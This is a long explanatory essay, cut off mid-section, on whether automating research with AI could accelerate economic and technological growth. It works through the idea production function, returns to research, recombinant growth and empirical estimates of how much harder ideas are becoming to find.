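AI that does research can bring discoveries sooner, but each discovery may also make the next one harder to find. Economists combine the two effects in the idea production function, an equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the ideas people already know:

*new ideas per year = constant × (research effort)^λ × (known ideas)^(1−β)*

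The stock of known ideas is measured by how much it raises output from the same inputs. If new methods let a bakery make twice as much bread with the same ovens and staff, its stock of ideas has doubled, whether that took one method or fifty. For a whole economy, the usual measure is total factor productivity (TFP).

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much duplication reduces the gain from adding researchers. If it is 1, twice as many food chemists find improvements twice as fast. If it is 0.5, doubling the number of chemists speeds up progress by only 41%, and doubling the pace takes four times as many. The gain is smaller because some chemists run tests that others have already run, and they all spend more time coordinating.

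The exponent β (beta) describes the rising difficulty of ideas. Earlier discoveries give later researchers a better starting point, but they also use up the easiest improvements, and β is the net result. Its role is clearer after dividing both sides by known ideas:

*growth rate of technology = constant × (research effort)^λ ÷ (known ideas)^β*

When technology doubles, the same researchers produce half the percentage growth they did before if β is 1, and the same percentage growth if β is 0.

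Paul Romer's 1990 growth model had a β of 0 and a λ of 1, so growth depended only on the amount of research. Charles Jones then showed that growth had stayed constant while research effort kept rising, according to slides from the economics research organisation NBER. In 1995 he generalised the equation to allow for this.

### With a fixed number of researchers

If research effort stays constant and technology starts out growing at 2% a year, how long each doubling takes depends only on β.

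| β | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 117 years | 933 years | 7,467 years |
| 1 | 50 years | 100 years | 200 years |
| 0.5 | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years |
| 0 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years |
| −1 | 25 years | 12.5 years | 6.25 years |

When β is 1, progress is additive. Technology that starts at 100 and gains 2 points in the first year gains 2 points every year, so growth is 2% at first but only 1% by the time technology reaches 200. When β is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains increase, but proportionally more slowly than technology does, so percentage growth still falls. When β is 0, growth is exponential. When β is below 0, growth is hyperbolic, and with a β of −1, technology in this example would become infinite in year 50.

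In general, each doubling takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With fixed effort, growth therefore accelerates only if β is negative, meaning each advance makes the next one of the same percentage size easier. Most measured values of β are positive.

### Two ways for ideas to multiply

People often call ideas "multiplicative". In one sense, this means that ideas multiply one another's effects. A dough method that yields 10% more bread adds 100 loaves a day at a bakery that makes 1,000, and 500 at one that makes 5,000. Ten such methods raise output 2.6-fold, whereas output would only double if each added 10% of the original amount. But if bakers find one such method every ten years, output grows by about 1% a year, and that rate never rises.

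For growth to accelerate, ideas must also make later ideas arrive sooner. *Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2019) uses the term "meta technologies" for tools that help people produce new knowledge, such as microscopes. A microscope may help a chemist find a better yeast for baking bread. Suppose the first 10% improvement takes ten years and each improvement shortens the wait for the next by a tenth. The waits are then 10 years, 9 years, 8.1 years and so on. They add up to 100 years, so infinitely many improvements would arrive within a century.

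Evidence that ideas compound is therefore not evidence that they accelerate. Compound growth at 2% a year needs only the first kind of multiplication.

### Better software means more researchers

Growth can also accelerate when β is positive, if ideas increase research effort. In Kremer's account of early history, better farming fed more people, who then had more ideas. Better software could have a similar effect. If programmers halve the computation an AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

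Ord shows what this does to the equation. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software. Research effort then equals the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software, and efficiency is also the technology that the research improves. Efficiency therefore enters the equation twice, once through effort with exponent λ and once through known ideas with exponent 1 − β. Multiplying the two terms adds their exponents:

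*gain in efficiency per year = constant × (chips)^λ × (efficiency)^(1+λ−β)*

With a fixed number of chips, progress accelerates if the new exponent is above 1. This happens when λ is larger than β, so that the returns to research, r = λ ÷ β, exceed 1. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as the extra researchers more than make up for the difficulty.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes r as the number of times output doubles when cumulative input doubles. Cumulative input is all the work done so far, which matters because technology builds on earlier work. In the paper's example, 200 units of input yield 20 units of output, and people put 2 of those back in, so input grows by 1%. Once input reaches 400, growing by 1% takes 4 units. If people still reinvest a tenth of output, output must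 have doubled to 40 to keep growth constant. If it has more than doubled, growth speeds up.

The next table applies this to software. It assumes a fixed number of chips, no duplication (λ = 1) and a first doubling of efficiency that takes one year.

| r | β | Length of each doubling | Efficiency after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 2, 4, 8 years | 11 times |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 year | 1,024 times |
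| 2 | 0.5 | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 years | infinite after 3.4 years |

When r is 0.5, the second doubling takes four times as much work as the first. There are only twice as many AI researchers to do it, so they need twice as long. When r is 2, the second doubling takes only 1.4 times as much work, so the doubled workforce finishes it sooner than the first.

r determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on λ. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, r is still 2, but each doubling takes 84% as long as the one before instead of 71%. Progress then becomes infinite after 6.3 years instead of 3.4.

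Even when r is below 1, the software loop can greatly speed up efficiency growth if the number of chips keeps growing. In the long run, the loop multiplies that growth rate by 1 ÷ (1 − r). Suppose the number of chips grows by 10% a year. If r is 0.5, efficiency grows by 5% a year without the loop and 10% with it. If r is 0.9, the loop raises efficiency growth from 9% a year to 90%.

So a tenfold rise in the growth of software is possible even if r never reaches 1. But the result is very sensitive to r, since an r of 0.8 gives only a fivefold rise. The rise would also be slow. With no duplication, growth would take about 24 years to get halfway from 9% to 90%. It would speed up during those years and then level off.

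### What the equation leaves out

No real feedback loop can keep r above 1 forever. Davidson and colleagues expect r to fall as a technology approaches its physical limits, so any acceleration would be the early part of an S-shaped curve. The equation contains no such limit. Ord points out that in models of this form, diminishing returns can slow progress but never stop it, because they reduce it by the same proportion however advanced the technology becomes.

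Research also may not follow such a smooth equation. Jones himself wrote in 2005 that "we have little reason to believe it is correct", in a passage that Agrawal and colleagues quote. He noted that one discovery might suddenly explain many puzzles, and that at other times research might stagnate for years. A value of r that fits the past is therefore weak evidence about technology many times better than today's.

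Ord adds that the software version describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Doubling efficiency gives twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. AI developers could also make the researchers smarter, so he regards the model as something like a lower bound.

Intelligence is much harder to put into the equation, because it has no agreed scale. The Elo ratings of chess programs, for example, have risen roughly in a straight line, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. People can therefore look at the same results and disagree about whether AI is accelerating. Total factor productivity (TFP) is less arbitrary, because it measures actual quantities of goods and services, and the claim that growth could rise tenfold for a decade is about output.

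### How much research would a tenfold decade take?

US TFP grew 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970, then 0.6% until 1994, 1.0% until 2004 and 0.4% until 2014, according to Robert Gordon's figures, which Agrawal and colleagues cite. A reasonable round starting point is 1% a year, so a tenfold rise would mean 10%.

If researchers don't duplicate each other's work, research effort must rise tenfold immediately to raise growth tenfold. It must then keep rising, because each year's progress makes the next year's harder. At a continuous 10% a year, technology improves 2.7-fold in ten years, so by the end of the decade research effort must be 10 × 2.7^β times its original level.

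| β | Effort needed after ten years (today = 1) | Growth in effort per year after the first jump | TFP growth in year ten if effort stops at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 2% | 8.3% |
| 1 | 27 | 10% | 5% |
| 3.1 | 220 | 31% | 2.4% |

The lowest value of β, 0.2, is close to economists' estimates for computer chips, and the highest, 3.1, is close to their estimates for the US economy as a whole. The last column shows what would happen if research effort rose tenfold and then stayed at that level. Most of the increase in growth would remain at the end of the decade if β were 0.2, but most of it would be gone if β were 3.1.

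Duplication greatly increases the effort required. If λ is 0.5, each effort multiple is squared, so effort must initially jump a hundredfold. After ten years, it must be about 150 times today's level if β is 0.2, 740 times if β is 1 and 49,000 times if β is 3.1.

Even 10% growth in TFP might fall short of the 20% threshold for explosive growth. In an economy that still relies on human workers, better technology leads people to build more capital, and income per person eventually grows about 1.5 times as fast as TFP, or 15% a year. Reaching 20% would require TFP growth of 13.3%. After ten years, the effort needed would be about 50 times today's if β is 1 and 830 times if it is 3.1, again assuming no duplication.

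People could not supply such increases, since the world's population has never grown by much more than 2% a year. Research can grow faster than the population for a while if more people become researchers. The number of researchers working to improve computer chips, adjusted for quality, rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, according to Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, while chip density kept growing at 35% a year. But that increase in researchers took 43 years and occurred in a single industry, which could recruit from all the others.

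A whole economy would run out of people to recruit as researchers. Suppose one worker in a hundred does research. Turning every worker into a researcher would raise effort a hundredfold at most, even if they were all equally good at it, and would leave no one to do any other work. With a β of 3.1 and no duplication, that would keep TFP growing at 10% for about seven years.

AI researchers could multiply much faster than human ones. Research effort must keep rising, though the growth rate need not. The extra effort could come from better software, cheaper chips or more spending on chips.

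Whether spending alone would be enough depends on β. Suppose income grows by 15% a year and people spend a constant share of it on AI researchers, whose price stays the same. Research effort then grows by 15% a year. After the initial jump, that is more than enough if β is 1 and there is no duplication. If β is 3.1, effort has to grow by 31% a year, so people would have to spend a rising share of their income on research or get about 17% more research per dollar each year. The second option would require ideas to improve research itself, though still at a steady pace.

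### A thousand ideas make half a million pairs

The idea production function gives a rate of discovery but doesn't explain where ideas come from. One answer is that people make new ideas by combining old ones. Thomas Edison, for example, got the idea of a domestic lighting network by combining his light bulb with the existing system for distributing gas.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500, about a hundred times as many. If a fixed share of pairs worked and testing them took no resources, knowledge would grow explosively, much as it does when β is −1.

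*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay from Clancy's website, works through an example that starts with 100 ideas and assumes that 1% of pairs are useful. Testing all 4,950 pairs gives 49 new ideas, for a total of 149. Those 149 ideas form 6,076 untried pairs, which bring the total to about 210. Growth looks unremarkable for several rounds and then accelerates sharply, reaching about 1,900 ideas after five rounds and about 17,600 after six.

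But somebody has to test the pairs. If each test costs $1 million, the entire US output of 2020, $21 trillion, could pay for 21 million tests a year. That covers the 1.6 million untested pairs available after five rounds but not the 153 million after six. From then on, income limits the number of tests. Ideas raise income, which pays for more tests, and growth settles at a constant rate as long as the same share of tests succeeds.

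Cutting the cost of each test from $1 million to $1,000 would delay this limit by only one round. Testing all 153 million pairs would then cost $153 billion, which is easily affordable. But the resulting ideas would make about 1.2 trillion new pairs, and testing those would cost more than fifty times US output.

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) introduced the combination of ideas into growth theory. It compares research to crossing plant varieties, and concludes that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn many possible ideas into usable ones. The theory can account for both a long acceleration and the steady growth of the past century. Early on, people have few ideas to combine, so each new one speeds up progress. Growth becomes steady later, when they have more combinations than they can test.

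A constant growth rate can still be high. If AI picked out promising pairs so well that 10% of tests succeeded instead of 1%, the same spending would produce ten times as many ideas. If good pairs remained plentiful and each was worth as much as before, growth would be ten times faster but would still not accelerate. The success rate could rise tenfold only twice, from 1% to 10% and then to 100%.

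### Why most combinations are no use

The assumption that a fixed share of combinations succeeds is doubtful. The economist George Akerlof reportedly asked Romer whether most combinations were useless, like chicken ice cream. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) replaced the fixed share with a theory of how useful ideas run out.

In Jones's model, each combination is a recipe with a randomly determined productivity, and people use only the best one they have found. As the best recipe improves, the chance that a new one beats it falls very quickly. If productivity follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, half of all recipes beat a productivity of 0, about one in six beats 1, and fewer than one in three million beats 5.

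The number of possible recipes grows just as steeply. Ten ingredients, each either included or left out, make 1,024 recipes, and 20 make about a million. In the simplest version of the model, the two increases cancel out, and productivity grows at the same rate as the number of ingredients that researchers have evaluated. That number grows with the number of researchers. Combining ingredients sustains growth, but growth speeds up only if research effort grows faster.

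Jones's evidence supports parts of this account. The share of US patents that combine existing technologies in a new way rose from half in the nineteenth century to more than three-quarters in recent decades. The yearly number of patents and academic papers has also risen substantially. His model predicts this rise, because each new idea is a small improvement and steady growth requires more and more of them. These figures describe how inventors work and how much they produce, but they don't show whether AI could speed up that output.

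Jones also assumes that researchers can evaluate an exploding number of recipes. The *Psychohistory* essay notes that this works if they can rule out hopeless combinations with no effort. If every recipe took substantial work to test, growth in his model would slow. The mathematician Henri Poincaré thought his mind did this sorting, since useless combinations hardly ever occurred to him. His experience doesn't settle whether anyone can keep doing it as knowledge expands. AI might help most with that.

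### AI as a search tool

Agrawal and colleagues model two ways AI could help researchers search. It could find existing knowledge they don't know about, as a search engine for scientific papers does. It could also predict which combinations are worth trying. One example Agrawal and colleagues give is Atomwise, a company whose AI predicts which molecules might make safe and effective drugs.

In their model, a researcher can use only a share of what is known, and that share shrinks as knowledge grows. If the number of ideas a researcher can use is the square root of the total, they can use 100 ideas out of 10,000, or 1%, but only 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1%. In that case, if researchers don't duplicate each other's work and their number grows by 1% a year, knowledge would grow by 2% a year in the long run.

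Better search tools raise the exponent, which is 0.5 for a square root and plays the same role as 1 − β in the idea production function. AI would have to increase the exponent to 0.95 to raise long-run growth from 2% to 20%. Out of a million ideas, a researcher could then use about 500,000 instead of 1,000. That sounds less far-fetched now that AI systems have read most of the scientific literature, though they may not be able to use everything they have read.

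Agrawal and colleagues assume that as knowledge grows, the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any AI. Under that assumption, better predictions speed up growth for a time but don't change its long-run rate. If AI instead kept even a small part of its advantage forever, the growth rate would eventually rise without limit.

They made this assumption partly because unlimited growth "would lead to the breakdown of any reasonable growth model". The return to steady growth is therefore built into the model, so we can learn little from it about whether AI could cause an acceleration.

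There is a separate reason to expect the number of possible combinations to eventually outgrow AI's ability to search them. The *Psychohistory* essay points out that 266 ideas can form about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. The US patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed categories, and no computer could check every combination of those. But a good search tool doesn't have to check them all, just as Poincaré didn't. And to raise growth tenfold for a decade, AI would have to stay ahead of the combinations only for those ten years.

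### Near and distant ideas

Some of the most valuable combinations join ideas from largely unrelated fields. When the first images from the Hubble Space Telescope were blurred, scientists sharpened them with existing algorithms, which doctors later adopted to detect disease early. Few people know both astronomy and medicine well enough to spot such a link, but AI might.

Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) ask in *Bridging Distant Ideas* whether firms would use AI this way. In their model, a firm chooses how different the ideas it combines should be. Distant ideas are harder to combine, but a successful combination brings a bigger advance and higher profits. AI makes every combination easier, especially distant ones.

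AI also helps the firm's competitors. A successful firm earns monopoly profits only until a rival comes up with something better, and a distant combination creates new opportunities for rivals to replace the firm. As AI does more of the research, firms therefore attempt more distant combinations at first but may later return to safer ones.

In Bazzichi and colleagues' main simulation, knowledge growth starts to accelerate when AI does about 80% of research tasks, and it keeps accelerating after that. With other settings, the acceleration starts at 25%, but growth peaks when AI does about 70% of tasks and then declines. The researchers chose these settings to illustrate the theory and did not estimate them from data, so the percentages are not forecasts.

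The model cannot show whether AI would make growth accelerate indefinitely, because it assumes that the price of AI rises in step with knowledge. That assumption keeps growth steady for any given share of automated research. The model does show that firms will not necessarily do more ambitious research when a tool makes it easier.

Early evidence on what scientists do with AI is mixed. Hao and colleagues (2026, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues) found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by nearly 5%. But Hill and Stein (2026) found that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, drew basic research towards proteins whose structure had been unknown.

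## Have ideas multiplied or only added up so far?

Economists have tried to measure β, the rising difficulty of finding ideas, from the record of the past century. The best-known estimates come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), which found that the same percentage improvement takes more and more research in almost every area it examined. Thomas Philippon, an economist at New York University, argues more radically that productivity never grew by a steady percentage, because each new idea adds to what people know without multiplying it.

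### Progress per researcher

Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it. If ten food chemists used to raise a bakery's output by 2% a year and it now takes twenty to do the same, research productivity has halved.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing research spending by what university graduates earn. A company that spends $10 million when graduates earn $100,000 a year counts as 100 researchers, even if some of the money goes on equipment. For the US economy, the paper compares investment in intellectual property with growth in total factor productivity (TFP) in each decade since the 1930s. Counting American researchers directly gives very similar growth in effort.

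In medicine, the number of new drugs that US regulators approve each year has shown little trend since 1970, while research effort has risen ninefold. Research productivity fell to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007 and then recovered to about a fifth. Bloom and colleagues warn that counting approvals gives a minor drug the same weight as a breakthrough. In farming, US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but research spending usually grew much faster.

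The table comes from the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019). Graduates may have become less talented on average as more people go to university, so the table is based on the assumption that pay for a graduate of constant ability rose one percentage point a year faster than the recorded average. The ranges for corn and cotton reflect two ways of counting the relevant research.

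| What improved | Period | Research productivity per year | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy (TFP) | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |
| Density of computer chips | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| US agriculture (TFP) | 1970–2007 | −2.7% | 1.6 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −8.9% to −5.2% | 3.8 to 6.4 |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −2.4% to +2.3% | −1.7 to 1.8 |

Without that allowance, β is 3.1 for the whole economy and still 0.2 for chips. Cotton is the one case where research may have become more productive.

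### Why chips look so different

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, but β is far lower for chips because it is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which the technology improves. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold in 43 years, or about 7% a year, while chip density kept growing by 35% a year. Research productivity therefore fell by about 7% a year, and dividing 7 by 35 gives a β of 0.2. In the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while TFP grew by only about 1.6%, so β is 3.1.

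Each doubling of chip density takes about 15% more researchers than the last to keep the same pace, while each doubling of the economy's TFP takes 8.6 times as many. The contrast remains when chip progress is measured by the semiconductor industry's TFP instead of density, since β is still only 0.3.

Whether research productivity fell depends on how progress is measured. At 35% a year, transistor density rises about 400,000-fold in 43 years, and so does the number of transistors that engineers add to a chip each year. Each researcher was adding more than 20,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971, but contributing only an eighteenth as much percentage growth. Both facts fit a β between 0 and 1, where ideas do better than add up but can't quite sustain exponential growth without growing research effort. Percentage growth is the relevant measure for a claim about growth rates.

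The economy can also keep growing when a technology becomes hard to improve, if researchers move on to newer ones. *Resetting the Innovation Clock* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2026) models firms that find their own technology harder and harder to improve and eventually exit, while new firms sustain growth by bringing in technologies with more room for improvement. This turnover could explain why we can't infer much about research in general from falling research productivity in corn. But it doesn't explain the decline in research productivity across the whole economy, because that measure already includes the new technologies.

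### A straight line instead of a curve

Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, left research effort aside and looked only at how TFP grows over time. The yearly gain rises in proportion to the level of TFP if growth is exponential, and stays the same if growth is additive.

Philippon imagined two forecasters in 1983 who had US TFP data going back to 1947. One extended the past percentage growth rate and the other extended a straight line. The straight line came much closer to actual TFP between 1984 and 2019. If TFP in 1947 is set to 100, it rose by about 2.45 points a year, which was 2.45% growth at first, but only about 1.2% once TFP had doubled and 0.9% by 2019. Economists have long puzzled over why US productivity growth slowed down. On Philippon's account, the percentage fell because TFP kept rising by about the same amount each year while its level grew.

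He then made ten-year forecasts for 23 countries between 1890 and 2019, using only the data available at each date. Straight-line forecasts did better than exponential ones in every country, and the exponential forecasts typically had errors 30 to 60% larger. TFP stayed close to a straight line even in Taiwan, where it rose fivefold between 1955 and 2017.

Better technology leads firms to build more capital, so income rises by larger and larger amounts even when TFP gains are constant. This helps reconcile constant TFP gains with the steady 2% growth in US income per person since 1870. Philippon found that a quadratic curve fits US income per person since 1890 slightly better than an exponential one, so a smooth chart of income is weak evidence that ideas compound. He puts little weight on the better fit because many curves fit the past well, so he compared forecasts instead.

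Philippon argues that a tool such as the microscope, which speeds up later discoveries, doesn't by itself make growth exponential. The medicines researchers find with it would also have to help people build better microscopes, and so on. He finds it hard to think of examples outside computer manufacturing, and he thinks such a loop is nearly impossible in services "short of a true AI revolution".

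Philippon also asked what would have happened if the surge in US productivity around 1930 had come 20 years earlier. Output per hour would now be twice as high if growth is exponential, but about 15% higher if it is additive. He finds the doubling wildly implausible, but his forecasts are much better evidence than an intuition about a history nobody can observe.

### Three breaks in four centuries

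A single straight line does not fit the whole record. Philippon found that the yearly gain rose sharply around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The table gives his estimates, with each country's TFP in 1890 set at 100.

| Break | Yearly gain before | Yearly gain after | New gain as share of TFP at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, about 1650 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.35% |
| Britain, about 1830 | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.8% |
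| United States, about 1930 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 3.3% |

He links the break around 1930 to electricity and the internal combustion engine. Engineers had invented both decades earlier, but factories and households were only then adopting them widely. So although Clancy could not see electricity's effect on a chart of US income, it may be visible in TFP as a yearly gain more than three times as large as before.

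The British figures are much less reliable. Philippon had no record of hours worked for those centuries, so he inferred TFP from income per person, assuming that hours worked per person didn't change. Hours probably did change, since cottage industries were spreading. Philippon's revised paper (2023) joined British data before 1930 to American data afterwards, and the last break became a ninefold jump. Much of the difference seems to come from switching countries.

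The breaks also weaken Philippon's conclusion that new ideas "do not multiply" the stock of knowledge. In his long-run model, the yearly gain stays constant until a new general-purpose technology, such as electricity, arrives. The new gain is then proportional to the level of TFP at that moment, so ideas add up within an era but multiply from one era to the next. He puts the chance of a break at no more than about 1% a year, or up to 10% in any given decade, but this estimate is rough because it rests on only three breaks.

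### How strong is the evidence for a straight line?

The straight-line forecast could have beaten the exponential one by luck. To check, Philippon simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth really was exponential, with random variation like that in the postwar United States. In just 2% of them, the straight line beat the exponential forecast by as much as it had in the real data. Among histories where growth happened to slow down, the share was 4%.

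Those simulations assume that the underlying growth rate never changes. If exponential growth had slowed for some separate reason, such as worse policy, the result would look much like a straight line, and it would be hard to distinguish the two by shape alone.

Callum Jones (no relation to the idea production function, which is Charles Jones's), López-Salido and Philippon made the test stricter in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026). They let the trend drift over time in both models, so that the exponential model could adapt to a slowdown. For each year, they used both models to assign probabilities to the possible values of US TFP ten years later, then scored each model by the probability it had given the actual outcome. They initially gave the additive model only a 10% chance and used the scores to update that belief. To avoid false confidence, they also shrank the differences in score to a quarter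 of their size.

The additive model's weight stayed near 10% until about the 1970s, partly because the break around 1930 made it hard to tell a straight line with a bend from an exponential curve. The weight then rose to almost 100% and stayed there, apart from a dip in the 2000s, until the data ended in 2022. The additive model's average squared error was less than half the exponential model's. The result held when the researchers allowed sudden breaks in the trend and when they re-estimated both models each year using only earlier data.

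Outside the United States, the additive model had smaller errors in 21 of 22 countries. The exception is Ireland in the paper's text but Greece in its published table. The Chinese data were inconclusive, since growth took off around 1980 and sped up again after 2000. In a later version of the paper, Jones and colleagues claim strong evidence only for the United States, where they call growth "conditionally additive". They describe the international data as consistent with the same pattern.

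A weight near 100% means the straight line almost certainly fits better than one particular alternative. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out a curve that bends upwards more gently than an exponential. If research effort were constant, such a curve would be consistent with a β somewhat below 1.

They also found that professional forecasters had made forecasts as if productivity grew in a straight line. Since then, the forecasters' median forecast for US productivity growth over the next ten years has risen from 1.3% a year in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026 (Kishor 2026, *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?*). Growth in a straight line would mean a falling percentage rate, so they may now expect a small break from it, though nothing close to a tenfold rise in growth.

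### How large a break would AI have to cause?

Suppose US TFP now stands at 100 and gains 1 point a year. To grow by 10% a year, it would have to gain 10 points in the first year and 24 in the tenth. In an economy with human workers, raising income by 20% a year would require TFP to grow by 13.3% a year, so the annual gain would have to rise from 13 points to 41 over the same period.

A single break followed by another straight line would have to be even larger. If the yearly gain jumped to 16 points and stayed there, TFP would end the decade about as high as with 10% growth throughout, but its growth would fall from 16% in the first year to 6.5% in the last. To keep growth at 10% or more every year, the gain would have to jump a hundredfold, to 100 points, which would double TFP in the first year.

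By comparison, the yearly gain in TFP rose about fourfold in Britain around 1830 and a little over threefold in the United States around 1930. The required break looks less extreme when gains are measured against the level of TFP at the time. The new gain was 0.8% of TFP in 1830 and 3.3% in 1930, so another fourfold rise would take it to about 13%. But extending a trend through so few points is guesswork, and if the yearly gain then stayed constant, TFP growth would fall from 13% to about 6% by the tenth year. Raising growth tenfold for a decade would take a large break followed by yearly gains that keep growing, and Philippon found no era in which they did.

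### Constant gains can hide rising effort

None of this shows what would happen if research effort rose far faster than it ever has. Philippon tests only TFP, and very different processes can produce the same straight line.

In the idea production function, the yearly gain in TFP stays constant if β is 1 and research effort is constant. If β is 3.1 and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the gain shrinks as TFP rises unless effort rises too. Keeping the gain constant while TFP triples, as roughly happened in the United States after 1947, would then take ten times as much research. Productivity may instead rise mainly through practice and imitation, with measured research making little difference.

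| What produced the straight line | Effort needed while TFP tripled | TFP growth just after effort rises tenfold | TFP growth ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1, constant effort | unchanged | 10% | 5% |
| β = 3.1, rising effort | ten times as much | 10% | 2.4% |
| Research makes no difference | any amount | 1% | 0.9% |

All three rows start from growth of 1% a year and assume that effort stays at its new level after the jump. They look identical in data on past TFP but imply different results from adding a large number of AI researchers.

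Jones and colleagues and Philippon both take the straight line to mean that the exponent on known ideas is about zero, or β = 1. That follows only if effective research effort was constant, but Bloom and colleagues found that it rose substantially. If more research produces more ideas, constant gains from rising effort mean that β was above 1, so new ideas became harder to find even in absolute terms.

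Philippon recognises much of this. He notes that a growing number of researchers could overturn the additive prediction, and he doesn't claim to have solved the puzzle of falling research productivity. He also mentions that in Charles Jones's theory of recipes, exponential growth in research effort can produce a straight line. If researchers try exponentially more combinations and use only the best, the best one may improve by a constant amount each year.

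### What if the measurements are wrong?

TFP growth seems to overstate how much ideas contributed, because it includes gains that have little to do with research. Philippon cites an estimate that 20 to 40% of the growth in US output per worker over about 60 years came from employers making better use of talented women and Black men, whom they had once largely kept out of skilled jobs. Better education also raised TFP, and when Philippon removed its effect, the yearly gains seemed to shrink slightly over time.

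Errors in counting research effort could make ideas look harder to find than they are. Much invention happens outside formal research budgets, and records from before the Second World War are sparse. If companies moved tinkering from the factory floor into laboratories, measured effort rose faster than actual effort. Ignoring duplicated work also makes ideas look harder to find, but this gives little reason for optimism about AI, because AI researchers might duplicate each other's work too.

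The average ability of researchers may also have fallen. *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* (Ekerdt and Wu, 2025) argues that the people best suited to research tend to enter it first, so average ability drops as the profession takes in a larger share of the workforce. Output per researcher then falls even if ideas are no harder to find. From earnings data, Ekerdt and Wu estimate that average ability has fallen substantially. Allowing for this decline nearly doubled their model's prediction of long-run growth in income per person.

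This kind of decline is temporary, since the share of workers in research cannot rise forever. It also wouldn't apply to copies of an AI system, which would all be equally able, so the past record may understate what additional AI researchers could do. But researcher quality would have to have fallen very far to bring β for the whole economy down to 1. Bloom and colleagues adjusted for less talented graduates. Over 85 years, their adjustment raises the pay of a graduate of constant ability to more than double the recorded average, yet it only reduces β from 3.1 to 2.5.

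Data on individual companies raise a different doubt, about whether ideas are getting harder to find. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tracked patents at all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research rose on average, and extra research produced at least as many extra patents as before. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in output per worker, and this link stayed fairly steady. The part of firms' growth that patents did not account for declined.

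Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Companies can split one invention into several patents, and in Charles Jones's theory the number of ideas rises because each is a smaller improvement. The steady link between patent growth and productivity growth counts against the simplest version of that explanation, in which patents have just become less valuable. But a company that already has many patents may need many more of them for the same percentage gain in productivity, because the link is between growth rates.

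If Bloom and colleagues are right, the obvious remedy for slow growth is more researchers, which AI could supply. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that this could help less than hoped if something else is the main constraint on growth. Asterisk suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. In Fort and colleagues' data, firms with more new ideas still grow faster, so AI researchers could help even then, but they would not by themselves restore the growth that firms used to get from other sources.

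## Can automated research outrun the rising difficulty of ideas?

With a β of about 3, research across the whole economy looks like a poor candidate for a process that speeds itself up. Chip research, with a β of 0.2, looks much better. But advances in one field also help others. Faster chips can run more AI researchers, who could then work on software, medicine or the next generation of chips.

The idea that machines could speed up their own improvement goes back at least to 1966, when the mathematician Irving J. Good wrote that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Economists later reduced his argument to one equation, in which a single number determines whether progress accelerates. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) breaks that number into parts that economists can try to measure.

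The model has three kinds of research: on AI software, on computer chips, and on everything else (general research). Better software and chips supply more AI labour to all three. General research also helps the other two by raising output, which pays for more computing.

### Two fields that help each other

In a simpler example, suppose AI does all the research in two fields, software and chips. Each field gets a constant share of the AI researchers, and the number of chips is fixed, so the amount of AI labour equals the efficiency of the software multiplied by the speed of the chips. Suppose also that β is 1.5 in both fields and that researchers don't duplicate each other's work.

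If software alone improves, each doubling of its efficiency doubles AI labour but makes the next doubling take 2.8 times as much effort (2 to the power 1.5), so progress slows by 29% each time. Progress would slow in the same way if only chips improved.

If software and chips both become twice as good, AI labour rises fourfold. Each field needs only 2.8 times as much effort to keep advancing at its previous rate, because only its own advances make it harder to improve. Progress in both fields is therefore 41% faster.

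| What improves | AI labour after one doubling | Effort needed for the next | Length of each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | 2 times | 2.8 times | 1, 1.4, 2, 2.8 years |
| Software and chips | 4 times | 2.8 times | 1, 0.71, 0.5, 0.35 years |

In this example, the returns to research (r) are 0.67 in each field, too low for either to accelerate alone. But progress in two fields linked like this accelerates if their returns sum to more than 1, and here they sum to 1.33. If β were 2 in both fields, the sum would be exactly 1 and progress would continue at a constant rate.

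### What 1% more AI labour leads to

The full model allows AI to do only some of the tasks in each field. If AI does 20% of the tasks in chip research, 1% more AI labour raises research effort by 0.2%. People do the other 80%, and their number doesn't change.

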